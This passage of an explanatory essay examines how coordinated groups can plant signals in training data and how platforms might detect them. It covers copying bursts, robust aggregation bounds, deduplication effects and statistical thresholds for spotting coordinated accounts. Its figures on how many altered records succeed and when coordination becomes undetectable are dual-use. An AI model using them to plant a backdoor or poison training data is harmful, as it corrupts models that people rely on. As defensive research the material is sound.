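which gives large sources more weight. Suppose one website supplies 100,000 of the million records and 900,000 different people supply one each. The average source supplies 1.1 records, which would give a design effect of 1.01 for ρ = 0.1. By Noonan's formula m is about 10,000, so the design effect is about 1,000, and the million records are worth only about 1,000 independent ones. One website with a tenth of the data is not far-fetched. The largest host in *RefinedGAW* supplies 9.3 percent of the web-page text.

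### Bursts of copying

Dependence also changes how suspicious a high count is. Suppose a phrase normally occurs 10 times a month in a million records, and this month it occurs 100 times. If the occurrences are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of 100 or more is about 5 × 10⁻⁶³, so a platform would be certain that something unusual had happened.

Suppose the phrase spreads in bursts, because one person posts it and others copy it. If each burst produces 100 copies, an average of 10 occurrences a month means an average of 0.1 bursts a month. The probability of at least one burst in a month, and therefore of at least 100 occurrences, is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent.

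| Copies per burst | Average number of bursts | Bursts needed for 100 occurrences | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.0000001 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.5% |

The phrase has the same average frequency in every row, so the platform can't use the average to determine which row applies. If bursts have 100 copies, a platform that monitors 10,000 such phrases would see about 950 of them reach 100 occurrences every month without any coordination. Bursts of that size are plausible, since Lee and colleagues found 280 clusters of near-copies in C4 with more than 5,000 pages each.

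Bursts also affect whether a group can plant a signal. Suppose that honest records carry the signal 10 times on average, always with a label other than the group's. Against an optimal classifier, five altered records succeed if fewer than five honest ones carry the signal. The probability of this is about 3 percent if the honest occurrences are independent, but about 90 percent if they come in bursts of 100, because most of the time there is no burst. Bursts make success less likely for a group with 100 altered records. Independent honest occurrences would almost never reach 100, but there is nearly a 10 percent chance of a burst that matches or outnumbers the group's records.

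### Accounts and records

The group's share α can refer to records or to the accounts that submit them, and the two may be very different. If 1 percent of accounts each submit 60 times as many records as the others, their share of the records is

0.01 × 60 / (0.01 × 60 + 0.99) = 38 percent

Acting together, these accounts could move the median of normally distributed records by 0.85 standard deviations. If every account had equal weight, they could move it by only 0.013.

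In some collections, a few users supply much of the data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied more than 500,000 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations contributed voluntarily by users. About 34 percent of the conversations involved writing fiction, but 2 percent of the users in this subset produced over 80 percent of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduces fiction's share to 7.1 percent. One person asked for more than 30 versions of a story about the same news editor. Nobody coordinated, but if a model were trained on every conversation, that story would appear in its training data far more often than its popularity justifies.

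A platform can respond by limiting each account's weight. If it trains many models that vote, it can also assign all of an account's records to the same model, so that its certificates count altered accounts instead of altered records. But giving every account equal weight helps groups whose members each submit few records. Suppose the 100 altered records come from 100 accounts, and the other 999,900 come from 9,999 accounts with 100 records each. The group then has 0.01 percent of the records but about 1 percent of the accounts, so equal weighting makes it about 100 times as influential.

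Counting accounts also works only if accounts correspond to people. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. Some datasets have no accounts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of a later version of WildChat, had to use internet addresses to guess which conversations came from the same user. The researchers discarded 3,099 addresses that had too many conversations or appeared in too many places or languages, since these were probably shared networks. These addresses made up less than 0.2 percent of the total but about a fifth of the conversations. The remaining data still had huge spikes in daily conversations and in the number of addresses.

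### Learning from untrusted batches

A platform that knows which records came from the same contributor can limit a group's influence much more tightly. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) consider a phone keyboard that learns from what millions of people type. Some of them might coordinate to change its suggestions, much as web users once made a search for "miserable failure" return George W. Bush's biography. Each contributor supplies a batch of m records, and a share α of the contributors may submit anything. The goal is to estimate how often honest people type each word.

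When each contributor supplies one record, a coordinated group that supplies a fraction α of the records can always cause an error of about α. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) illustrates this with two possible worlds whose records look the same. In one, honest people always type A, and a group with 1 percent of the records types B. In the other, nobody coordinates, and people type B 1 percent of the time.

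The two cases are easy to tell apart when each contributor supplies 1,000 records. If everyone types B 1 percent of the time, most batches contain about ten Bs. If a small group types all the Bs, 99 percent of the batches contain none and the rest contain 1,000. To stay hidden, the group must submit batches that resemble honest ones, in which a word's frequency varies by chance by at most about 1/√m, where m is the number of records per batch. A share α of such batches can move the overall frequency by only about α/√m.

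Honest contributors may also differ from one another. Let η be the furthest that any honest contributor's distribution lies from the one the platform wants to learn, where the distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all words. The error of Qiao and Valiant's method is at most a constant times η + α/√m. They also prove that no method can reliably achieve an error below

2η + α/√(2m)

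however many people contribute. For a group with 1 percent of the contributors, this lower limit is:

| Records per contributor | Honest contributors identical (η = 0) | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0027 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 0.0021 | 0.020 |

Larger batches help a great deal when honest people are alike and very little when they differ by even 1 percent.

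Qiao and Valiant's method was impractical, because its running time grew exponentially with the number of possible words and its guarantee covered only groups with less than 1/900 of the contributors. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast algorithm that can handle any share below one half. It works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a set of words, and calculate how often each contributor uses them.
2. Find the median of these frequencies across contributors.
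3. Give each contributor near the median a score of zero, and score the others by their squared distance from it.
4. If the total score is higher than honest contributors could plausibly produce, delete contributors at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until it is not.
5. Repeat for other sets of words until no set has an excessive score, then combine the remaining batches.

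Each contributor that step 4 deletes has at least a 95 percent chance of belonging to the group, so the platform also gets a fairly reliable list of suspects. In simulations with up to 49 percent bad batches, the algorithm was nearly as accurate as one that knew which batches were bad.

Whether grouping records by account helps detect the group of 100 records depends on how many accounts submitted them. Suppose honest people give one star 20 percent of the time. A single account that gives 100 one-star ratings is 20 standard deviations above the expected frequency. If 100 accounts give one star each, each account looks the same as the 20 percent of honest single-rating accounts that gave one star, so grouping the records doesn't help detect them.

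### Honest contributors who disagree

Disagreement also makes robust training harder. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, study contributors who each send a gradient computed from their own data. Let g be the average gradient of the honest contributors, and ‖g‖ its length. The paper assumes that the average squared distance between an honest contributor's gradient and g is at most

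G² + B²‖g‖²

At the model that suits the honest contributors best as a whole, g is zero, so G limits how much they still disagree there. B limits how fast their disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can withstand a share of bad contributors as large as

1/(2 + B²)

If B is 0, this is the usual breakdown point of one half. It falls to one third for B = 1 and to one sixth for B = 2.

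In a small example, three people contribute data for a model with one parameter. One person's data favour the value 0, another's favour a distant value z just as strongly, and the third person's data fit every value equally well. If one of the first two is dishonest, the platform can't tell which, so one dishonest contributor in three is enough to defeat any method. Of the two honest people, one has a nonzero gradient and the other has a gradient of zero. Their average is half the nonzero gradient, and each person's gradient is exactly that far from the average, so B is 1. With four indifferent people instead of one, there are six contributors, the platform still can't tell which of the first two is dishonest, and B is 2.

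Most contributors are indifferent about rare inputs, because their data have no bearing on how a model should respond to them. Suppose only 10 contributors in a million supply honest data about some phrase. For the parameter that controls the response to that phrase, B² is about 100,000 and the breakdown point is about 10 in a million. A group of that size also has a local share of one half, so robust statistics and the theory of planted signals give the same threshold.

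Disagreement is costly even below the breakdown point. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

αG² / (1 − (2 + B²)α)

With 16 percent bad contributors, raising B from 0 to 2 makes this 17 times larger.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits. Each of the ten honest contributors had images of only one digit, which made them more specialised than most real contributors would be. All four robust aggregation rules tested failed once more than a quarter of the contributors were bad. Disagreement among the honest contributors can explain why the rules failed so far below one half, but the rules themselves may also be partly responsible, since none of them is known to reach the best possible breakdown point.

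### The argument that large models cannot be made safe

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue more broadly that, because users differ, a large model trained on their data cannot be both highly accurate and secure against altered data. They accept that training can be made secure if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. But people complete a sentence such as "my name is" differently, and collecting more data from each person doesn't remove those differences.

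Their main theorem about altered data concerns an average of vectors, such as gradients, from N users. Up to f of the users may be dishonest, and each vector has length at most Δ. No method can guarantee an error smaller than

fΔ/(N − f)

The proof again compares two cases that produce the same data. Suppose N − f vectors of length Δ point one way and f vectors of the same length point the opposite way. In the first case, the f users who sent the opposite vectors are dishonest. In the second, they are an honest minority, and f of the other users are dishonest. The honest average differs between the two cases by 2fΔ/(N − f), so any single estimate must be wrong by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

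For a model with 10¹² parameters, El-Mhamdi and colleagues take Δ to be about a million, the square root of the number of parameters. If one user in 1,000 is dishonest, the error can then be as large as 1,000, which is a thousandth of Δ. Clipping, which caps the length of each vector at Δ before taking an ordinary average, has an error of at most about twice the theorem's limit. So when honest users differ this much, no robust method does much better than clipping. The limit is still proportional to the dishonest group's share, so the theorem doesn't show that a small group can have unlimited influence.

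The risk is greater if the group can concentrate its whole effect in one direction, such as the model's response to a single phrase. If honest vectors differ by only 1 or 2 in that direction, an error of 1,000 could overwhelm them. But a group that controls only training records may not be able to produce the vectors it wants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that altered data can do as much harm as arbitrary gradients, but it covers linear and logistic regression and relies on convexity, which large neural networks lack. Their argument is more convincing as a claim that greater security reduces accuracy than as a proof that every large model is unsafe.

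Honest users are also not independent of dishonest ones, because disinformation campaigns try to persuade real people to repeat their messages. If 100 coordinated posts lead 2,000 other people to repeat a claim sincerely, the group's share of the data includes only the first 100 posts, but the model trains on all 2,100. A perfect list of the group's members wouldn't include the 2,000, and a platform that deleted their posts would be removing honest opinions.

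### Robust methods that allow for dependence

Some methods can handle both bad data and dependence if the dependence has a known form. Dependence over time is the simplest case. Suppose a platform predicts each day's complaints from the previous day's, using a formula fitted to pairs of consecutive days. One altered day corrupts two pairs, so a fitting method that tolerates errors in up to half of the pairs may fail once a quarter of the days are altered.

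Researchers often describe people who influence one another with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It treats each person as making a yes-or-no choice that depends on the choices of their neighbours in a network. *Robust Estimation for Dependent Binary Network Data* (2025) gives a way to estimate the strength of this influence. The estimate is much less sensitive to contamination than the standard one, and it can be just as precise on clean data from many kinds of large network. A platform could use a similar method to measure how much its users copy one another.

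*Outlier-Robust Learning of Ising Models Under Dobrushin's Condition* (2021) allows arbitrary corruption of a constant fraction of the samples, as long as no member of the network depends too strongly on the others. Each sample is a snapshot of the whole network, and the snapshots are independent of one another, but a platform may have only one network to observe.

*Robust Estimation for Random Graphs* (2021) estimates how often two honest members of a network are linked when some other members have arbitrary connections. Each member's list of connections is much like a batch of records, so the error caused by a given share of bad members shrinks as the network grows.

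### What deduplication repairs

Developers mostly deal with dependence by deleting copies. This makes the number of records a better guide to the amount of information, and it reduces verbatim memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. A model trained on data with exact copies deleted memorised 1.2 percent of those passages, compared with 3.6 percent without deletion. For passages that occurred more than about 100 times, deletion made no difference, possibly because deletion methods fast enough for huge datasets miss some copies.

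Deduplication also reduces 100 identical altered records to one. But if a group's records are not identical, deduplication can raise the group's local share by removing copies of honest records. Suppose an honest page carrying the signal appears 1,000 times, alongside 100 altered records. The altered records have a local share of 9 percent. If the platform reduces the 1,000 copies to one and the altered records all survive, their local share rises to 99 percent.

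Much partial repetition remains after developers delete near-identical documents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured it in a corpus cleaned this way. Lines that occurred only once made up 54 percent of the text, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11 percent. The most frequent passages were mainly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while the less frequent ones included quotations and ordinary paragraphs.

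The number of copies that survive can depend on how the developers divide up the work. Large datasets often have to be split into N parts, each of which is searched separately. Wang and colleagues analyse a version that keeps a passage only where it is the sole copy in its part. If a passage has C copies, the average number that survive is

C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

With 100 parts, about 37 copies of a passage that appears 100 times remain, while a passage that appears 1,000 times almost certainly disappears. Wang and colleagues instead count copies across the whole dataset and choose how many to keep, with stricter limits for long or very frequent passages.

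Deleting every copy isn't always best for the model. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), the developers of FineWeb, a large web corpus, removed copies only within each crawl of the web because models trained after removal across all crawls performed worse. *Olmo 3* notes that frequently copied pages tend to be of slightly higher quality, and that its procedure discards this information. A platform that wants to know how large honest bursts usually are would also need to know how many copies there were, so it should record the counts before deleting anything.

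Matching text is an unreliable sign of dependence. Reviewers who repeat a rumour in their own words are not independent, but a duplicate filter would not connect them. Wang and colleagues point out that short phrases can recur without any copying. Ten customers who write "gave me a rash" may never have seen one another's reviews, and a platform that kept only one of those reviews would then discard nine independent reports.

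## Can a group be found from how its members behave?

A platform can also look at the accounts behind such reviews. Suppose the ten customers who wrote "gave me a rash" also reviewed the same toaster within an hour of one another, and the same suitcase a week later. No single review would look odd, but ten strangers would rarely keep reviewing the same products at about the same time by chance. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the accounts in a campaign may look ordinary individually but still stand out as a group.

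Nearly all research on this question concerns social media. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 papers, most of them about Twitter. The usual method links two accounts if both do the same thing to the same item, such as reposting one post, within a set time of each other. An algorithm then divides the resulting network into clusters of closely linked accounts.

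The choice of time window strongly affects the results. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tried windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 known campaigns. With short windows, clusters made up mostly of campaign members contained very few outsiders, but such clusters were rare in some campaigns. Longer windows detected slower campaigns but also included ordinary users who had shared the same popular posts.

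### What independent accounts would do

A clustering algorithm returns clusters for any network, including a random one. A platform therefore needs a null model, a description of how people behave without coordination, to judge whether the similarity among accounts is unusual. The simplest baseline is a comparison group of ordinary accounts.

Such a comparison overturned a claim that states had coordinated their campaigns on Twitter. Twitter used to publish data from accounts that it had removed and linked to government campaigns, which it called information operations. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this data to report strategic interaction among thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested this with control accounts, which had used the same hashtags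 on the same dates but didn't belong to the operations. For each pair of states, they measured how much the two operations' accounts interacted or resembled one another, and then did the same for the controls. If the states had worked together, the operations' accounts should have scored higher than the controls.

Chance could easily explain the apparent connection between the operation run from Qatar and the one run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. A comparison with the controls gave p-values of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. None of the 197 tests was significant, and the smallest p-value among the pairs that looked at all suspicious was 0.39.

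This doesn't prove that states never cooperate. Some of the operations were small (11 accounts for Bangladesh and 29 for Qatar), and the controls may have been a poor match. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), which introduced the control accounts, calls the question of what makes a good control "debatable".

### From pairs of accounts to a block of scores

A platform that doesn't yet know who the members are can't set them against controls. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, instead randomise the times at which accounts acted, and ask how often chance alone brings two accounts as close together as they really were. Their method works as follows:

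1. Choose one kind of activity, such as using a hashtag, and find every pair of accounts that acted on the same item.
2. For each shared item, measure the average time between an action by one account and the next action by the other.
3. Redraw the times 100 times according to a null model. If r of the redrawn versions have an average gap no longer than the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/101.
4. Combine the p-values for all the items that the pair shares into a single value, p.
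5. Turn p into a score, −ln p − 1.

If the null model is right, the scores of independent accounts average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 3.6. Pairs that never acted on the same item get a score of 0.

The scores form a table with one row and one column for each of the n accounts. If k of the accounts coordinate, the k(k − 1)/2 pairs among them form a block of raised scores, whose average is the signal strength, μ. The rows of the block are scattered through the table, because nobody knows which accounts belong together. Mathematicians call the task of finding the block the planted submatrix problem, and had already worked out how strong the signal must be in closely related cases.

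The score of a single pair provides almost no evidence of coordination. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and about 500,000 of them will have a p-value of 0.01 or less by chance, while a group of 50 accounts has only 1,225 pairs. To find the group, a test has to use the tendency of all the group's pairs to score higher together.

### How strong the signal must be

The simplest test adds up all the scores in the table. With 10,000 accounts, chance typically moves the total by √50,000,000, or about 7,070. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs and adds 1,225μ to the total, so μ must be 5.8 to match the noise. For a group of 500, which has 124,750 pairs, a μ of 0.057 is enough.

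A better test for small groups uses the largest eigenvalue of the table, much as spectral signatures do with a model's features. This test can detect the group if the signal μ satisfies μ(k − 1) > √n. For a group of k = 50 among n = 10,000 accounts, μ must exceed 100/49, or about 2.0.

A platform with unlimited time could instead check every possible set of 50 accounts and pick the one with the highest total. This would work down to a signal of about 0.66, but there are about 10¹³⁵ such sets.

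If the signal is weak enough, no test works, however long it runs. Iannucci and colleagues put this limit at approximately the smaller of

√(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)) and √2·n/k²

They call detection impossible below this limit, easy where one of the two fast tests works, and hard in between. The table gives the thresholds for the two groups just described and for two versions of the running example.

| Accounts (n) | Members (k) | Impossible below | Easy above |
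|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The signals are easier to picture as p-values. Independent pairs have a median p-value of 0.5. Under the distribution that Iannucci and colleagues assume for coordinating pairs, a signal of 2.0 lowers the median to about 0.12, but a signal of 0.057 lowers it only to 0.48. A group of 500 can therefore be detected from a similarity too slight to notice in any one pair.

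The labels "impossible" and "easy" are approximate. Below the "impossible" limit, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 0.34, so a test could still do somewhat better than guessing. At the "easy" threshold for 500 members, the total is only one standard deviation higher than expected without a group, so a platform that accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate would notice the group about a quarter of the time. The total also can't show who the members are. Known fast methods of identifying them need a signal of roughly the eigenvalue threshold, which is 0.2 for this group.

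Whether any fast test can solve the hard cases depends on an unproved assumption, the planted clique conjecture. It concerns a network of n people in which each pair is linked with probability one half, except for k secretly chosen people who are all linked to one another. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can find these k people when k is much smaller than √n. Decades of work have produced none, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). Cryptographers trust the conjecture enough to build encryption on it, as in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026). If the conjecture holds, no fast test for groups of √n or more can do substantially better than adding up the scores. The proof doesn't cover smaller groups, such as 50 members among 10,000 accounts. For those, "hard" means only that these two fast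 tests fail.

For a group of 100 among a million accounts, detection is easy only when the signal is above about 10, which corresponds to a median p-value of about 0.0005. The platform can detect much weaker signals by narrowing its search. If it examines only the 1,000 accounts that reviewed the sunscreen, and all 100 members are among them, the threshold falls to 0.14. But it then has to allow for the number of products it checks. If it runs a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each of 10,000 products, it will get about 500 false alarms.

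### Several kinds of activity

Members of a group may share hashtags, links and replies as well as reposts. Suppose they coordinate equally strongly in M kinds of activity, and chance affects each kind independently. Adding a pair's scores across all M kinds multiplies the average score by M but the standard deviation by only √M. The signal is therefore √M times as strong relative to the noise, and every threshold is divided by √M. With seven kinds of activity, the easy threshold for 50 members among 10,000 accounts would fall from 2.0 to about 0.8.

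Combining the evidence helped much less with real operations. In a typical operation, Iannucci and colleagues could test the average pair in only 1.34 of the seven kinds of activity. Different members also took part in different activities, so the combined scores mixed strong signals with weak ones. Combining the evidence moved more cases into the easy range, but every operation that was easy to detect from the combined evidence was already easy to detect from at least one kind of activity alone.

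### The test on 26 operations

Iannucci and colleagues applied their method to 26 information operations whose members Twitter had already identified. This gave them 199 cases, each of them one operation seen through one kind of activity or through all of them combined. They measured the signal from the known members, which a platform looking for an unknown group couldn't do. They also compared four null models:

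| How the null model redraws the times | Cases rated easy | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole period of that activity | 84% | 0.36 |
| Evenly over each account's own active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| On the same date, following the account's usual hours | 54% | 0.24 |
| From the times at which anyone acted on the item | 36% | 0.18 |

The null models differ in which similarities they attribute to ordinary behavior. If two people both post at lunchtime every day, their similar hours count as evidence of coordination under the first two null models but not under the third. Only the fourth accounts for the surge in activity when thousands of people repost breaking news within minutes.

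The F1 scores in the table measure how well the eigenvalue method identified the members from one kind of activity at a time. The best median, 0.62, came from reposts of individual posts under the second null model. The best of 20 earlier methods had a median of 0.39 on the same operations. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers told the new method how many members to look for, whereas the earlier methods were scored only on the cluster that best matched the members. The new method failed where the theory predicted it would, with a median F1 of at most 0.04 in cases rated hard or impossible.

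The first two null models, which were cruder, worked better than the other two. They don't account for daily routines or breaking news, so even control accounts appeared to coordinate under them. The other two corrected much of this but also missed real coordination. The fourth detected no signal in half of the cases, partly because the dataset includes only a sample of ordinary users, so many posts and links had just two accounts acting on them. If each of the two acted once, their actual timing can never look unusual compared with times redrawn from those same two times.

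The method also found statistically significant clusters almost everywhere. Under the first two null models, 16 cases fell in the impossible range. The eigenvalue test was significant in all 16, but the accounts it picked out never included significantly more members than a random selection would. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all kinds of activity, typically only 4 to 22 percent of the accounts the method picked out were members, depending on the null model. The selected accounts acted together 1.5 to 3.8 times as strongly as the real members did. Panayiotou and colleagues likewise found that how often the accounts in a cluster shared the same posts was a poor guide to whether they belonged to a campaign. A platform that treats a tight cluster as proof of a conspiracy will often accuse people who only share an interest.

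### Groups that somebody has already caught

Twitter had found and removed all 26 operations. Groups that hid successfully aren't in the data, so the results probably overstate how well the method would work on them.

Data collection may also have made the members easier to recognise. Researchers gathered at most 100 posts per control account, and only from dates when the operation was active. If two control accounts' records cover ten days and everyone posts at random times, a post from one has about a 1 in 120 chance of falling within an hour of a given post from the other. For two members whose records cover two years, the chance is about 1 in 8,800. The same closeness in time therefore looks over 70 times rarer for the members. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that such differences help explain the success of the second null model.

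A detector's score can also depend heavily on the group it is used on. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) tested two simple detectors, one based on shared retweets and one on synchronised posting. Both had an F1 of 0.99 on a network of 1,140 automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. Across 32 information operations, the retweet detector's F1 averaged 0.53 and the synchronised-posting detector's averaged 0.76.

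Ariyarathne and colleagues' own method averaged 0.88 on those operations. It records how much an account's behaviour changes from one session to the next and compares that pattern with those of accounts already labelled as members or controls. They tested each account with a classifier trained on all the others. This is therefore good evidence that a platform can find the last members of a group when it already knows the rest, but much weaker evidence that it can find a new group.

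### False alarms among a million accounts

When a group is rare, even a very accurate test can flag mostly non-members. Suppose a test correctly flags 99 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. In a set of a million accounts that includes 100 members, it would flag 99 members and 9,999 non-members, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to the group. If a moderator spent five minutes on each flagged account, checking them all would take about 840 hours.

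The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent for half of the flagged accounts to be members. A rate that low is also hard to measure, because 10,000 verified innocent accounts would produce only about one false alarm.

A second test with the same accuracy would leave 98 members and about 100 innocent accounts if the two tests made their mistakes independently, but they probably wouldn't. A fan who is online all day and reposts everything about one band may well be flagged by both. The platform also can't assume that only members form clusters, because many clusters of ordinary users turned up around the 26 operations.

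This problem can be hard to see in published scores. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and controls, and on average 89 percent of the accounts they flagged were members. This implies that they wrongly flagged roughly 11 percent of the controls. At the same rates, a platform with 100 members among a million accounts would flag about 88 members and 110,000 other accounts.

### One person or a hundred

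A cluster of 100 accounts that act together may belong to 100 people who have made an agreement, or to one person. This makes no difference to a median of all the records, because the group's share of the records is the same either way. It matters a great deal if the platform gives each account equal weight. In the earlier example, 100 small accounts among about 10,000 had 1 percent of the total weight. If one person runs all 100, the platform should count them as a single account, which lowers the group's share to 0.01 percent. If they belong to 100 people, merging them would give the whole group the weight of one person.

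Someone who runs many accounts may leave clues that a group of real people wouldn't. Mannocci and colleagues list several that researchers have used, including bursts of new accounts, similar usernames and signs of automation. All of them can mislead. A school class may open 30 accounts in the same hour, some automated accounts openly identify themselves as bots, and false accounts run by hand show no automation. Real campaigns also often mix different kinds of account. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that combine authentic, fake and duplicated accounts, and notes that some campaigns now use compromised accounts, whose owners may never have agreed to take part.

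AI agents make it cheaper to run many accounts. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) collected a month of activity by 11,874 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They counted an episode as coordinated if enough agents acted on the same post or comment close together in time and soon after it appeared. About 98 percent of these episodes lasted less than a day. Posts with coordinated engagement received about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without it. That comparison is partly circular, because a post needs a burst of early interactions to count as coordinated, and a post that was simply popular would also qualify. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that their labels aren't ground truth and that coordination isn't necessarily malicious.

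In 2019 Facebook limited its definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to operations in which fake accounts are central. In 2021 it added a category for networks of "primarily authentic users" who organise to break its rules and cause harm. Drivers who agree under their own names to alter their data fall outside the first definition. Whether the second covers them depends on what counts as harm, which a statistical test cannot determine.

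A group that organises in public is easier to investigate. If it announces that its members will review a certain sunscreen in April, the platform can test that one claim instead of searching through millions of possible groups. It can compare April's reviews with March's and look for accounts that had never reviewed cosmetics before. But a public campaign also prompts reviews from people who never joined it, such as customers who read about the sunscreen in the news and report their own rash.

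Panayiotou and colleagues point out that grassroots movements and orchestrated campaigns can leave the same traces. Researchers know little about how often their methods would flag harmless coordination. Mannocci and colleagues found no work on coordination that was authentic, spontaneous and harmless. They also warn against misusing detection tools to silence certain groups or minorities.

### From social media to training data

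These methods suit social media unusually well because every action comes with an account, an exact time and an item that other people can also act on. A platform that trains a model on its own users' records may have all of this, but a developer that trains on crawled web pages often has much less. Many pages don't name an author, and the crawl date may be months or years after the page was written. The developer could treat each website as an account and each link as an item, but none of these studies tested how well that works.

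Training records also often resemble one another without being identical. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) faced this problem on TikTok in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, because people crop, caption or re-edit a video before reposting it. They had to match similar images, speech and descriptions instead of exact copies. This revealed possible coordination that exact matching would have missed, but it also made false matches possible. Two unrelated videos may use the same popular song, just as two unrelated reviewers may use the same writing assistant.

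A bigger difficulty is that many contributors submit very little. In Iannucci and colleagues' method, one shared item can't give a pair of accounts a score above 3.6. Higher scores require the pair to act together repeatedly, which can't happen if each member of the group submits only one review. Suppose 900 honest sunscreen reviews are spread evenly over a year, and the group's 100 all arrive on the same day. Honest customers write about 2.5 reviews a day, so a daily count reveals the burst. Comparing all 499,500 pairs of reviewers adds almost nothing, because the comparisons come from the same 1,000 posting times and are far from independent. Neither approach can show whether the reviewers had agreed to act together or had all seen the same television report the night before.

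Drivers for a ride-hailing company are at the other extreme, since each may produce thousands of timed records, which would give the platform plenty of repeated behaviour to compare. But drivers also respond to the same rush hours, rainstorms and concert nights, and if the null model leaves those out, the platform will regularly mistake these shared responses for coordination.
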